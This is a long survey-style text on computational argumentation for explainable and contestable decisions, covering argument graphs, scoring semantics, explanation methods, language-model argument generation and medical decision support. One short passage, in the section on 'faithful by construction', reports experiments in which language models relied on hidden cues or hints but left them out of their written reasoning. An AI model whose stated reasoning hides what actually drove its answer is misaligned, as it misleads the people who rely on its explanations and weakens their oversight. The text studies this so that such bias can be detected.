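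The choice between a Bayesian network and argumentation depends on what the designer knows. A Bayesian network is preferable when there are data on how often tests fail and diseases occur, because anyone can then check its probabilities against outcomes. However, it can need many probabilities. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 unless the designer simplifies the table. The network also gives only the probability of weak kidneys, so choosing a treatment requires a further judgement about harms and benefits. Argumentation is more suitable when the reasons are rules, priorities or exceptions without frequency data, as when two guidelines conflict.

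### Where the base scores come from

Civit and colleagues list sources of base scores in earlier systems, including expert judgement, users' votes, film critics' ratings and activity inside neural networks. Han and colleagues use AI models to estimate base scores.

Potyka's tutorial suggests scoring a source by its track record. If an expert has been right t times and wrong f times, the score is t / (t + f). To avoid extreme scores based on little evidence, the designer can add imaginary cases to both counts, but has to decide how many. For an expert with five correct and two wrong assessments, adding one case to each count gives 6/9, or 0.67, while adding ten to each gives 15/27, or 0.56.

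Civit and colleagues instead ask users to rank the arguments and to say where one matters much more than the next. Their method then spreads the arguments' starting scores over a chosen range. In the feeding example, the user puts safety far above relaxation, and relaxation slightly above enjoyment. With a range of 0.2 to 0.8 and "much more" counting three times as much as "more", the scores are 0.8, 0.35 and 0.2. Under quadratic energy, the slow pace then wins, whereas the fast one won narrowly when all arguments started at 0.5. The ranking affected the results more than the range and ratio did, but those settings also sometimes reversed the choice.

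A track record measures reliability, while a ranking measures what the user cares about. In Yin and colleagues' medical example, a symptom's initial weight can reflect its severity. A designer who mixes such scores in one graph could let a patient's dislike of hospitals count against the accuracy of a blood test. Han and colleagues' version of a QBAF also puts weights on the arrows, so the designer can at least score an argument's validity separately from its bearing on its target.

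Small changes in these scores can reverse a recommendation. In the joint pain case, raising P from 0.5 to 0.58 lifts A to 0.502 under DF-QuAD, and the program recommends the drug. Few doctors could say whether a failed course of paracetamol should score 0.5 or 0.58. If every base score could be wrong by 0.1 in either direction, A could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.70 under DF-QuAD and from 0.42 to 0.70 under quadratic energy. Yin and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing semantics keep rankings stable under small changes. A program can at least compute such a range and, if it includes the threshold, report that the recommendation is not settled.

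## Turning the result into an explanation a person can challenge

A doctor who learns that the drug scored 0.454 against a threshold of 0.5 still does not know which arguments lowered its score, or what would change the advice. To explain this, the program has to select the arguments that affect the result. Printing the whole graph might be enough with five arguments, but a real file can hold dozens, most of them irrelevant to the question. Printing only the accepted arguments can still include irrelevant ones. In the ASPIC+ version of the joint pain case, the failed paracetamol, P, has no arrows, so it belongs to every extension even though it affects nothing.

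### Selecting the arguments that matter

In *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, Borg and Bex (2024) choose which arguments to include in an explanation by following the arrows that represent attacks. One argument attacks another, directly or indirectly, if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from the first to the second, and defends it if the number is even. They explain why a program accepts an argument by listing its defenders in the extension, and why it does not by listing the direct and indirect attackers that the extension does not defend against.

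In the version of the case where the kidney rule has priority, the grounded extension is {B, D, P}. The program accepts B because D defends it against C. Its reasons for not accepting A are B and D, which protects B. The list for D is empty because nothing attacks D, and Borg and Bex suggest that a program should then report that there is no conflict to explain.

A dispute tree, unlike a list, shows which argument answers which. The root is the argument that needs explaining, put forward by an imaginary proponent. Each of the proponent's arguments has all its attackers below it, and each attacker has one reply below it. The tree for B has a single branch. B, the argument that the patient should not get the drug because the kidneys are weak, is attacked by the argument that the sample was mislabelled, which is attacked in turn by the argument that the note about mislabelling concerns another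 patient. If every branch ends with an unattacked argument from the proponent, the root is in the grounded extension. When two arguments attack each other, the branch repeats forever, so the program has to cut it off and report that the argument is defended only by its own counterattack.

Trees can still be long, and Borg and Bex shorten explanations by selecting arguments that are sufficient or necessary. A set of arguments is sufficient for A if it is conflict-free and defends A and its own members against every attack. An argument is necessary for A if no admissible set contains A without it. In the earlier example, two contradictory notes assign the blood sample to different patients, one in bed 4 and the other in bed 7. Either note is sufficient to defend A against the kidney argument, so neither is necessary. But if the arguments based on these notes both use the premise that the ward's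 notes are reliable, that premise is necessary, because every sufficient defence relies on it. Examining the premises therefore identifies the assumption a doctor should check, which the graph alone does not show.

### What would have happened otherwise

People often test a reason by asking whether the result would change without it. *Beyond But-for Test* (Liu, Shao and Liao, 2026) shows how this but-for test can mislead. Suppose the bed 7 note is a later correction of the bed 4 note, so it attacks both the earlier note and the kidney argument. A stands because the correction defeats B. If the program deletes the correction, the earlier note becomes acceptable again and defeats B instead, so A still stands. The but-for test therefore finds that the correction was not a cause.

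Liu and colleagues borrow a remedy from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causality. Adapted to arguments, a set of arguments with certain labels (accepted, rejected or undecided) causes A's acceptance under three conditions:

1. The arguments really have those labels, and the program really accepts A.
2. Changing the label of at least one of them, while holding some other arguments at their actual labels, changes A's label.
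3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

In the example, the program keeps the earlier note rejected and also rejects the correction. Nothing then counters B, so A is no longer accepted, and the correction counts as a cause. When two notes agree with each other, deleting either one alone doesn't change the result, but rejecting both does, so the definition counts the pair as the cause.

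This better identifies which argument produced the result, but it answers a different question from the one a doctor may be asking. In a real file, the earlier note could not stay rejected once its only attacker was gone. If the doctor wants to know whether withdrawing the correction would change the treatment, the but-for test gives the useful answer, which is no. The definition is also permissive in graphs with cycles, where Liu and colleagues count something as a cause if A's label changes in at least one possible outcome. They leave the stricter version for future work.

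Many questions also have an unstated alternative. "Why the antiviral?" may mean "Why the antiviral and not the antibiotic?" *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) answers such questions by scoring each argument's influence on both options and subtracting one score from the other. In the paper's invented case of a patient with a cough, the antiviral ends with a strength of 0.356 and the antibiotic with 0.237. A high white blood cell count hardly affects the antiviral's strength, but it favours the antibiotic, so of all the symptoms it counts most against choosing the antiviral over the antibiotic. The possibility of asthma lowers both strengths, so its effects almost cancel out. If our doctor asks why the program prefers another strong painkiller to the anti-inflammatory, the kidney argument explains more than the failed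 paracetamol does, because it applies to only one of the two drugs, while the failed paracetamol supports both.

### Scoring each argument's influence

For numerical graphs, an attribution score measures how much one argument contributes to another's strength. Yin and colleagues use three kinds:

- **Removal:** the strength of A minus what it would be without the argument.
- **Gradient:** the rate at which A changes when the argument's base score changes slightly.
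- **Shapley:** the argument's average effect on A when the program adds the arguments one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Under DF-QuAD, where A ends at 0.454, the joint pain case gives these scores:

| Argument | A without it | Removal | Gradient | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: weak kidneys, so no drug | 0.800 | −0.346 | −0.558 | −0.367 |
| P: paracetamol failed | 0.154 | +0.300 | +0.600 | +0.246 |
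| D: the note is in the wrong file | 0.704 | −0.250 | −0.336 | −0.088 |
| C: the sample was mislabelled | 0.420 | +0.034 | +0.048 | +0.063 |

All three methods give the same signs, but P ranks first by gradient and B ranks first by the other two. D's score shrinks from 0.250 to 0.088 under Shapley because D has an effect only if B and C are added before it, which happens in a third of the orders. The Shapley scores add up to −0.146, which is A's final strength minus its base score of 0.6. The removal scores add up to −0.263, so a program should not present them as shares of the result.

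Removal and Shapley scores rank these four arguments in the same order, but they can disagree when arguments duplicate each other. Suppose a drug starts at 0.5, two separate blood tests each give an objection of strength 0.9, and one supporting argument has a strength of 0.3. DF-QuAD puts the drug at 0.155. Removing one objection raises it only to 0.2, because the other is still there, so each objection has a removal score of −0.045. Removing the supporter lowers the drug to 0.005, so the supporter has a removal score of 0.15. That is more than three times the size of either objection's score, even though the objections are why the drug ends up below 0.5. The Shapley scores are −0.2475 for each objection and 0.15 for the supporter, which ranks both objections above the supporter.

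A doctor who suspects that one of the tests is faulty needs the removal score, which correctly shows that discarding that test would change little. Shapley values are better for a doctor who wants to know why the drug scored so badly. A list of "most important arguments" alone doesn't show which of these questions the program has answered.

### How far the scores would have to move

*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* turns the problem around and looks for changes to base scores that would produce a desired ranking, preferably with as little total change as possible. To apply this to a threshold, the designer can add a dummy argument with a score of 0.5 and no arrows, and ask for A to finish at least level with it. If only one score may change, the options are:

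| Score | Now | Needed for A to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.577 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.717 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.762 |
| C | 0.7 | impossible |

Even if C were set to 1, it would raise A only to 0.468, because D counters C so strongly. The smallest change in the table is to P. The table is a warning that the recommendation is not settled, but it gives the doctor no reason to change P.

If two treatments have exactly the same attackers and supporters, and their own base scores are fixed, no change elsewhere can reverse their order under any of the common semantics. In other cases a suitable change may exist, but the program may fail to find it. *Strength Change Explanations* tested a search method under DF-QuAD on random layered graphs of 59 to 104 arguments, with 100 graphs of each of four shapes. For each shape, the search succeeded on at least 99 graphs when every score could change, on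 between 24 and 87 when only the middle layers could change, and on at most three when only the first layer could change. In a medical graph the first layer would usually hold the patient's findings, which are what a patient or doctor is most likely to dispute. A failed search does not prove that no such change exists, so the program should not tell a user that the decision cannot change.

### Making a challenge

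In contestation, a person challenges a conclusion, a premise or a weight, and the system recomputes in response. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes challenges to a single output, to the reasoning behind it, and to the model as a whole. In its example, a bank's rules refuse loans to people without continuous employment and count any career break as an interruption. An applicant can object to the refusal or to how the rules treated a break for parental leave, and a regulator can object to the definition of continuous employment without reference to any applicant.

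An applicant who is told only "career breaks counted against you" has less to challenge than one who is shown the rule. Counterfactual explanations commonly list what an applicant could do to get a different result. Leofante and colleagues point out that such explanations leave out the possibility that the decision was wrong.

With an argument graph, a challenge to the advice about the joint could go as follows:

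1. The program shows the dispute tree and the scores.
2. The doctor chooses a target and gives a ground, such as a second, correctly labelled blood test with a normal result.
3. The program checks that the doctor may change this part of the graph and that the ground refers to something in the file.
4. It adds the test as a new argument against B and recalculates B, then A. The other strengths stay as they were, because no arrows lead to them from the new argument.
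5. It shows the old and new results side by side and keeps the old graph.

The doctor could instead dispute a premise, an attack or a weight. Each row below starts from the original graph, with an invented score of 0.9 for the new test.

| Challenge | Change to the graph | New strength of A |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's note is about this patient after all | remove D | 0.704 |
| The kidney rule does not cover so short a course | remove the arrow from B to A | 0.800 |
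| The failed paracetamol deserves more weight | raise P to 0.6 | 0.514 |
| A second blood test is normal | add an argument against B | 0.770 |

If the doctor makes several changes at once, the program should also work out which of them mattered. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2024) defines explanations for this. Suppose the doctor adds the second test and raises P to 0.6. Either change alone would reverse the advice, so the doctor would have to undo both to get the old advice back. A colleague who reviews the case can then see that the new recommendation does not depend on the questionable change to P.

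### Keeping out unfounded challenges

All four challenges in the table reverse the advice, so a system that accepted any of them on request would let users choose the answer. Dung's semantics are especially vulnerable because they accept any argument that nothing attacks. If a user typed "the kidney rule does not apply here", the system would accept it unless the graph already contained a counterargument. DF-QuAD has the same weakness, since a challenge entered with a score of 1 can reduce the score of the argument it attacks to 0.

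Leofante and colleagues require grounds for a challenge, and a designer can enforce this by using the critical questions of an argument scheme as an entry test. Anyone who bases a claim on a witness has to name the witness, and anyone who bases one on a test has to point to the result. The program can then treat the challenge as an ordinary argument that others may attack. If a second doctor finds the nurse's note and objects that the sample was mislabelled, the program can immediately respond with D. The designer can also use permissions to limit what each person may change. A patient might be free to correct facts about their own history but not the weight of the kidney rule. Changing the rule itself should need wider approval than changing one file, because it would affect every later patient.

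Changes to weights are the hardest to check, because there is no obvious test of whether a weight should be 0.6. One option is to require anyone changing a weight to give the reason as a new argument, which others can see and dispute. None of this prevents a false but well-documented challenge. The program can check that a laboratory report exists, but a person has to judge whether it is right.

### Whether contestation needs argumentation

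Leofante and colleagues argue that a contestable system needs explanations, grounds, interaction and a means of redress, and that computational argumentation is "ideally and uniquely suited" to provide them all. Dispute trees and attribution scores provide explanations, formal dialogues provide interaction, and research on revising frameworks provides redress. Arguments from the person and the machine can also take the same form. Their position paper supports its claim with separate pieces of earlier work, and they acknowledge that combining these into a complete system would take considerable engineering.

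Their loan example doesn't need an argument graph, because it is a list of three rules. The applicant can read the rule about career breaks, and the bank can correct it by adding "except for parental leave or training". A scoring table would be enough if the decision depended on a handful of independent factors, since a user could dispute an entry or its points and add up the total again. Leofante and colleagues also cite FIND, a tool that shows users word clouds for the features a text classifier has learned and lets them switch features off before further training. It makes a neural network partly contestable without an argument graph.

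The objection succeeds for decisions of that kind, but it is weaker when one challenge is a reply to another. In a scoring table, the nurse's note would have to add points for the drug, although it is only a reason to ignore a blood test. With no kidney result in the file, the note should count for nothing, but a simple table would still add its points. A rule list can handle this with an exception, then an exception to the exception when the note turns out to be in the wrong file. By then it has the structure of C and D, but without a record of who raised each point and how it was answered. So "needs" is too strong as a general claim. Argumentation is worth the extra effort where objections interact and people must be able to see why an earlier one failed. A designer should try the rule list first.

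### Graphs fitted to another model

In the cases so far, the graph produces the advice. An explanation drawn from it is faithful if the program reports the arguments and strengths it actually used. A successful challenge changes the decision because it changes the computation. The explanation can still mislead by leaving something out, and the arguments themselves may be bad.

Researchers also use argument graphs to explain neural networks and other opaque models. Some of these graphs are exact translations of the model. Yin and colleagues use a correspondence, due to Potyka, in which each neuron becomes an argument and each weighted connection becomes an attack or a support. They tested it on a network they had deliberately trained to be biased. Using data from COMPAS, a tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending, they raised the risk labels of about 70% of the African-American defendants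 rated low or medium. For one defendant whom the trained network rated as medium risk, race had the smallest gradient score of the eight inputs, −0.018. When they asked why the rating was medium and not low, race had the largest score, 0.276. Across 141 cases in which changing only the recorded race lowered the rating from medium to low, asking this second question raised race's average rank by influence from 5.16 to 2.62.

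The contrastive question revealed a bias that the ordinary one had not, but the researchers had selected those cases by changing the race and watching the output. That simpler test reveals the bias without a graph. The scores are faithful to the network's arithmetic, but the 16 hidden neurons it calls arguments have no premises that a defendant could dispute.

Other methods make the graph smaller and easier to read, as SpArX does with its sparse argumentative explanations, or train a simpler model to imitate the original. Such a graph only approximates the model, to a degree that can be measured, and it may produce the same output for different reasons. If a user deletes an argument from the graph, the network's answer will not change unless somebody retrains the network, edits it or adds a correcting step after it. A system that offers these explanations should tell users how closely the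 graph matches the model and what will happen to the model if their challenge succeeds.

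## Using language models to write the arguments

In most of the systems described so far, a person had to write the arguments, or the rules from which a program built them. That is manageable for one painful joint, but an adviser on arbitrary questions would need someone to anticipate every argument in advance. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can write arguments on almost any subject on request. Han and colleagues divide the systems that use them into four stages:

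1. **Construction:** a language model writes arguments, or takes them from documents, and labels which attack or support which.
2. **Assessment:** a model scores or ranks the arguments.
3. **Formal reasoning:** an ordinary program applies a semantics to the graph.
4. **Decision:** a fixed rule, such as a threshold, turns the result into an answer, or a language model reads the result and answers.

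ArgEval and ArgMed-Agents apply this process to medical decisions, but researchers have tested it mostly on checking factual claims.

### Asking a model for both sides

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) prompts a model for one short argument supporting a claim and one attacking it. The model may answer "N/A" if it has no convincing argument. A deeper version adds an argument for and against each of those two, which makes seven arguments including the claim. A second prompt elicits the model's confidence in each argument as a percentage, which becomes that argument's base score. DF-QuAD then computes the claim's final strength, and the program labels the claim true if the strength is above 0.5.

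Their opening example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model output "false" both when asked directly and when told to reason step by step. In the argumentative version, the supporting argument scored 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70. The claim's final score was 0.75, so the verdict was "true". But DF-QuAD gives 0.75 only if the claim started at about 0.71. The two arguments therefore added about 0.04, and the verdict would have been the same without them.

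The claim's starting score, which can be a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate, also matters in the wider results. On 500 claims adapted from medical exam questions, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly. With one argument on each side, it was right 83% of the time if the claim started at its own estimate and 74% if the claim started at 0.5. Freedman and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and dataset. An argumentative version had the highest accuracy in six, and in five of those the claim started at the model's estimate. They conclude that the method performs comparably to step-by-step reasoning. That is fair for the versions that use the estimate, but much of their accuracy may come from the estimate and little from the arguments.

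The method's main attraction is that users can correct it. In one case, a user noticed that an attacking argument was fallacious and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrected the verdict. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web version in which users can change scores with a slider, add their own arguments, or upload documents for the model to draw on.

### Taking the arguments from documents

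When a language model writes an argument using only what it learned in training, the user has no source to check. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by searching a collection of documents and giving the model the best matches along with the question. The matches often disagree, and a model that reads them all at once may rely on the wrong one.

Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, turn the retrieved passages into a graph:

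1. The claim and each of the top five or ten passages become arguments with a base score of 0.5.
2. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the program drops the irrelevant ones.
3. The model lists which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other, and the program draws these arrows in both directions.
4. Quadratic energy, in its continuous version, gives the final strengths, and the claim counts as true at 0.5 or above.

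In their example, two passages support the claim that coffee improves cognitive performance and one contradicts it. The claim's final score is 0.67. A user who distrusts the study behind the first passage and trusts the one behind the contradicting passage can change the passages' scores to 0.1 and 0.9, respectively, which lowers the claim's final score to 0.46.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on health claims (PubHealth) and on claims by US presidential candidates, with Reddit discussions as evidence (RAGuard). These are the accuracies for GPT-4.1-mini with ten passages:

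| Method | PubHealth | RAGuard |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 83.8% | 72.5% |
| Plain retrieval | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| ArgRAG | 89.8% | 80.4% |

Retrieval made the ordinary model worse, while ArgRAG beat both alternatives with all three models tested. When every passage is irrelevant, ArgRAG discards the search results and uses the model's direct answer. This protects it from bad matches and may explain part of its advantage, independently of argumentation.

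Drawing the arrows in both directions has a drawback on the web, where many pages copy one another. Suppose one passage supports a claim, another contradicts it, and the two contradict each other. The claim stays at 0.5. If the search also returns a reprint of the first passage, the two copies support each other and both attack the contradicting passage, so the claim rises to 0.71 without any new evidence. A designer should merge passages with a common origin before building the graph. The explanation also does not cover the search, so a user cannot see why some passages entered the graph and others did not. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) criticises ArgRAG and similar systems for not making retrieval interpretable.

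### Translating a text into rules

Guidelines and contracts contain rules with exceptions, which ASPIC+ represents better than a list of passages for and against does. In LLM-ASPIC+, by Fang, Li and colleagues, a language model extracts priorities between rules from the text, and an ASPIC+ program computes the grounded extension. A language model then uses that result to help produce the final answer.

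Models still make many mistakes when they do the ASPIC+ reasoning themselves. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 1,440 problems of twelve kinds, such as translating a description into rules, working out which claims stand, or changing a theory so that a given claim falls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0% completely, and Qwen3.8 27B solved 39.2%. Qwen solved 51.1% of the problems that used the last-link principle for comparing arguments, but only 27.2% of those that used the weakest-link principle. Training raised the score of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 20.4% to 53.3% on problems it had not seen. By comparison, two separately written ASPIC+ programs agreed on every status they computed in 11,400 evaluations. Since such programs already exist, a designer has little reason to leave this calculation to a language model.

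The work can also be divided without a graph of arguments. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), a model writes programs in answer set programming, a kind of logic programming that handles defaults and exceptions. A solver runs each program and returns structured feedback, which the model uses to correct it. The combination improved on unaided models by an average of 52% in relative terms, and the paper attributes most of the gain to the correction loop. A solver can detect rules that do not run or that conflict, but it will accept a false rule that is consistent with the others.

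### Training a model for the task

The argumentative LLMs of 2024 used language models without further training. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train models to write and score arguments. Their system judges a claim false if its strength is at most 1/3, true if it is at least 2/3, and uncertain in between. Every claim starts with a strength of 0.5. The model may write any number of arguments for and against the claim, but these arguments do not attack or support one another.

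Training the scoring model relies on DF-QuAD being differentiable, which lets a program trace an error in the claim's strength back to each argument's score. Suppose a true claim has a supporter with a score of 0.6 and an attacker with a score of 0.5. The claim ends at 0.55, but its target is 1, so training nudges the supporter's score up and the attacker's down. A separate training process rewards the model that writes the arguments when the claim's resulting strength falls in the right range.

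The table shows results for the model Qwen3-8B. The first dataset has equal shares of the three verdicts. The second, AVeriTeC, contains real claims that people had checked. Its figures average the accuracy on each verdict, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Method | Mixed claims | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no training | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct answer, trained on labelled examples | 65.9% | 44.6% |
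| Direct answer, trained by reward | 59.2% | 48.5% |
| Arguments, untrained scores | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, trained scores | 67.7% | 46.0% |

Training the scores clearly helped the argumentative method, but its lead over the best direct method on the mixed claims was within the margin of error. Training the model that writes the arguments added little, and combining the two kinds of training did slightly worse than training the scores alone. With a second model, Gemma, the best argumentative versions scored below the direct answer on both datasets.

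Results on the mixed claims may also overstate how well the system recognises uncertainty. The uncertain claims came from debate topics, while the true and false ones came from trivia-like questions, so a model could do well by learning to distinguish debate topics from trivia. AVeriTeC doesn't have this problem, and all the results on it are much lower.

### Whether the graph improves the answers

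Han and colleagues compared these methods in November 2026, mainly with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their first test used 2,186 questions from six collections of debates. The questions included whether a side in a formal debate won over more of the audience, whether the petitioner won a US Supreme Court case, and what Wikipedia's editors decided to do with an article. These questions are about which side prevailed, and that side was not always right.

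Their redesigned method, Qnt-Arg, gives each speaker in the transcript an agent that argues from that speaker's perspective. It scores arguments and arrows separately, as described earlier. The claim's starting score comes from a decision model, which returns scores for fixed answers instead of writing text.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argumentative LLM, one level of arguments | 65.7% |
| Language model asked directly | 74.4% |
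| Majority of five answers from the language model | 76.4% |
| Decision model asked directly | 77.0% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels of arguments | 78.4% |

The argumentative LLM did nearly nine points worse than asking the same language model directly. This version started every claim at 0.5, which had also been the weaker option in 2024. Han and colleagues tested Qnt-Arg with parts removed. Starting from 0.5 lowered its accuracy to 74.8%, and merging the two kinds of score lowered it to 76.7%. With both changes it reached 72.4%, almost eight points above the argumentative LLM with the same number of levels. Most of that gap probably arises because Qnt-Arg builds its arguments around what the speakers said, while the argumentative LLM generates one argument on each side regardless of the debate.

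Qnt-Arg answered only 31 more of the 2,186 questions correctly than its own decision model did. This gain came entirely from questions on which the decision model was unsure. Where the decision model's confidence was at least 0.8, the arguments corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. When the ordinary language model supplied the starting score instead, accuracy was 75.3%, below a majority vote of five answers. A team without a good decision model might therefore do better by asking the same question five times and taking the majority answer.

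The formal calculation improved the result. Han and colleagues reached 78.4% by applying DF-QuAD to the arguments, relations, scores and starting estimate, and 75.1% by giving a language model the same inputs and asking it to judge.

The second test was fact-checking with retrieved documents. Here the new method, Qlt-Arg, treats passages as arguments and gives each a credibility score. When two passages contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. In one case, a headline reported that a hot pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus, while the article below it said that vomiting had torn it. The article's text scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text defeated the headline. A language model then reads all the passages with their credibility scores, along with a list of those in the grounded extension, and answers. With ten passages, the accuracies were:

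| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval, language model | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Plain retrieval, decision model | 76.3% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| Qlt-Arg on every question | 80.3% | 77.9% | 82.0% |
| Qlt-Arg only if the extension rejects a passage | 78.4% | 80.5% | 84.0% |

ArgRAG scored below plain retrieval with the language model on all three datasets, with both five and ten passages. This reverses Zhu and colleagues' result. One likely reason is that retrieval badly misled the models in their tests, leaving ArgRAG many errors to correct. In the newer tests, retrieval raised the language model's accuracy by ten points on AVeriTeC and barely changed it on the other two datasets.

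The grounded extension kept every passage in 73% of the CONFACT cases, 82% of the AVeriTeC cases and 94% of the DeepFact-Bench cases, so in those cases the formal step did not distinguish between passages. Han and colleagues therefore tried using Qlt-Arg only when the extension rejected a passage and plain retrieval otherwise, which improved results on two datasets and worsened them on CONFACT. On CONFACT, the list of accepted passages helped only when combined with the credibility scores. The language model scored 78.2% with neither, 76.7% with the list alone, 78.5% with the scores alone and 80.3% with both.

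A designer should first count how often the documents for the intended task conflict. If they rarely do, plain retrieval is simpler and about as accurate, and the program can build a graph only when they do conflict.

### How far "faithful by construction" goes

In their 2026 paper, Freedman and colleagues call their system's explanations "faithful by construction" because the verdict follows from the arguments, the scores and the formula. That is true of the calculation, but the record starts only after the model has written and scored the arguments. It doesn't show why the model chose a particular objection or scored it 0.7 rather than 0.4. MYCIN's record went further back, to rules a person had written and answers the doctor had typed.

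Written step-by-step reasoning has a weaker link to the answer, since the answer does not have to follow from the steps. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning did not mention the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that newer reasoning models also often failed to mention hints they had used.

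An argument graph ensures that the answer follows from the stated reasons, but a hidden influence can still bias those reasons. A model that leans towards "false" because of an irrelevant cue may write a stronger attack or give the support a lower score, and DF-QuAD would then compute a biased verdict from those arguments and scores. Designers can test for this as Turpin and colleagues did, by adding a cue that should not matter and checking whether the arguments or scores change.

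Training on verdicts makes the scores harder to interpret. In the example of the true claim, training lowers the attacker's score whether or not the attacker is a good argument. Freedman and colleagues compared their models' scores with a ranking of arguments by quality, which GPT-5 had produced and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had confirmed. The rank correlation was 0.88 for the untrained scores and 0.71 for the most accurate trained version. Extra training on ranking and consistency raised it to 0.92, but accuracy on the mixed claims fell from 67.7% to 58.4%. Replacing DF-QuAD with quadratic energy brought accuracy with the extra training back up to 68.0%, so good scores and good verdicts may be compatible. Until a designer has checked that trained scores reflect argument quality, they are better described as numbers that help produce the right verdict than as judgements of the arguments.

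The guarantee disappears if a language model makes the final decision, as in Qlt-Arg and LLM-ASPIC+. In Qlt-Arg the model has access to the rejected passages and may rely on one of them. If it does, an explanation that lists only the accepted passages leaves out the real reason. Qnt-Arg keeps the guarantee because a threshold determines the answer, but its starting score comes from an opaque model. Such a system should show the starting score next to the arguments and tell the user whether the arguments changed the verdict.

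### Invented premises, missing objections and unstable scores

A language model can support an argument with a fact it has made up. This is most dangerous under Dung's semantics, as are unfounded challenges from users. Freedman and colleagues warn that fluent arguments can make a wrong verdict more credible, and recommend combining the arguments with retrieved evidence, sources and human review. A designer can require a source for each argument, but someone still has to confirm that the source supports the premise. If the graph is large, a reviewer can start with the arguments that most influence the result. A logic solver can catch some of the remaining errors. Galitsky proposes translating a model's reasoning into defeasible logic programming so that a solver can flag unsupported steps and contradictions, such as a diagnosis that does not fit the patient's laboratory values.

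Missing objections are harder to notice because the graph looks complete without them. Suppose an argumentative LLM with two levels of arguments judged whether the patient with the painful joint should get the drug. The kidney argument would be on the first level and the mislabelled sample on the second. The reply that the nurse's note is in the wrong file would need a third level. With the base scores used earlier, DF-QuAD gives the drug a score of 0.704 without that reply and 0.454 with it, so the depth limit alone would reverse the advice. ArgLLM-App also generates at most two levels, to avoid overloading users, although they can add a third by hand.

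A program can look for objections that a model missed by prompting it with the critical questions of an argument scheme, or by prompting several different models and merging their arguments. A designer can measure how many objections a model misses by testing it on old cases in which experts recorded theirs.

A language model may score an argument differently when only its wording changes. Freedman and colleagues used GPT-5 to rephrase arguments without changing their meaning, and Qwen3-8B to score each version. The scores had an average variance of 0.013, or a typical deviation of about 0.11. In the joint pain case, raising the score of the failed paracetamol by 0.08 reversed the recommendation, so rephrasing a sentence could do the same. Training for consistency cut the variance to between 0.005 and 0.006, or a deviation of a little over 0.07, which is still close to 0.08. In 2024, Freedman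 and colleagues also found large differences in accuracy between equivalent prompts, for direct questions as well as for arguments. Zhu and colleagues found that ArgRAG's accuracy varied more with the wording of the prompt when the model also had to label relations between passages.

A program can score several paraphrases of each argument and check whether the verdict stays the same across the resulting range of scores. Freedman and colleagues also suggest sampling several answers, or using the probabilities that the model assigns to possible scores. These methods measure only how much a score varies, so they can't detect when a model gives the same wrong score every time. Detecting that requires cases with known answers.

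## Medical decisions: conflicting guidelines and trials

Medicine is a good field for testing argumentation because doctors already publish their reasons for and against treatments, and researchers can compare a program's advice with the doctors' own. Researchers have built programs that advise doctors during consultations, combine trials with conflicting results, and plan treatment for patients whose conditions call for incompatible drugs.

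### Advice during a consultation

John Fox, who helped bring argumentation into medical decision-making in 1992, later developed PROforma, a language for writing guidelines that a computer can run. For each decision, the guideline lists the options and the arguments for and against each one. Every argument has a condition, such as "the patient has asthma", and the computer counts only the arguments whose conditions match the patient's record. It then recommends the options with the most support.

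PROforma arguments do not attack one another, so the method is closer to a scoring table than to Dung's graphs. The author can turn an objection into a condition, for example by requiring a valid blood sample for the kidney argument, but the doctor then sees neither the objection nor the answer to it.

The CAPSULE experiment, which Fox and other researchers published in 1997, tested whether computer support improves prescribing. Forty-two general practitioners in Oxfordshire prescribed for 36 simulated patients based on real consultations, and each doctor worked with three levels of support. The prescribing score measured how closely the prescriptions matched expert recommendations. Both result columns give medians.

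| Support | Cases where the doctor ignored a cheaper, equally effective drug | Prescribing score |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical list of drugs | 50% | 6.0 |
| List of preferred drugs | 36% | 6.8 |
| The same list, with explanations available | 35% | 6.7 |

The list of preferred drugs improved prescribing, and the explanations added almost nothing. The explanations may still have some value, since doctors could choose whether to open them and the experiment did not test whether they helped doctors catch bad suggestions. But a designer who only wants doctors to follow a sound list more often may not need to explain it.

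*Evidence-based guidelines and decision support services* describes a PROforma system for assessing suspected breast cancer. In an experiment with simulated cases, 24 breast clinicians departed from the guideline in 60 of 120 decisions without the system and in 16 of 120 with it. The effect is large, but the experiment compared the system only with no support, so a simple reminder of the guideline might have produced much of it.

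### Combining trials that disagree

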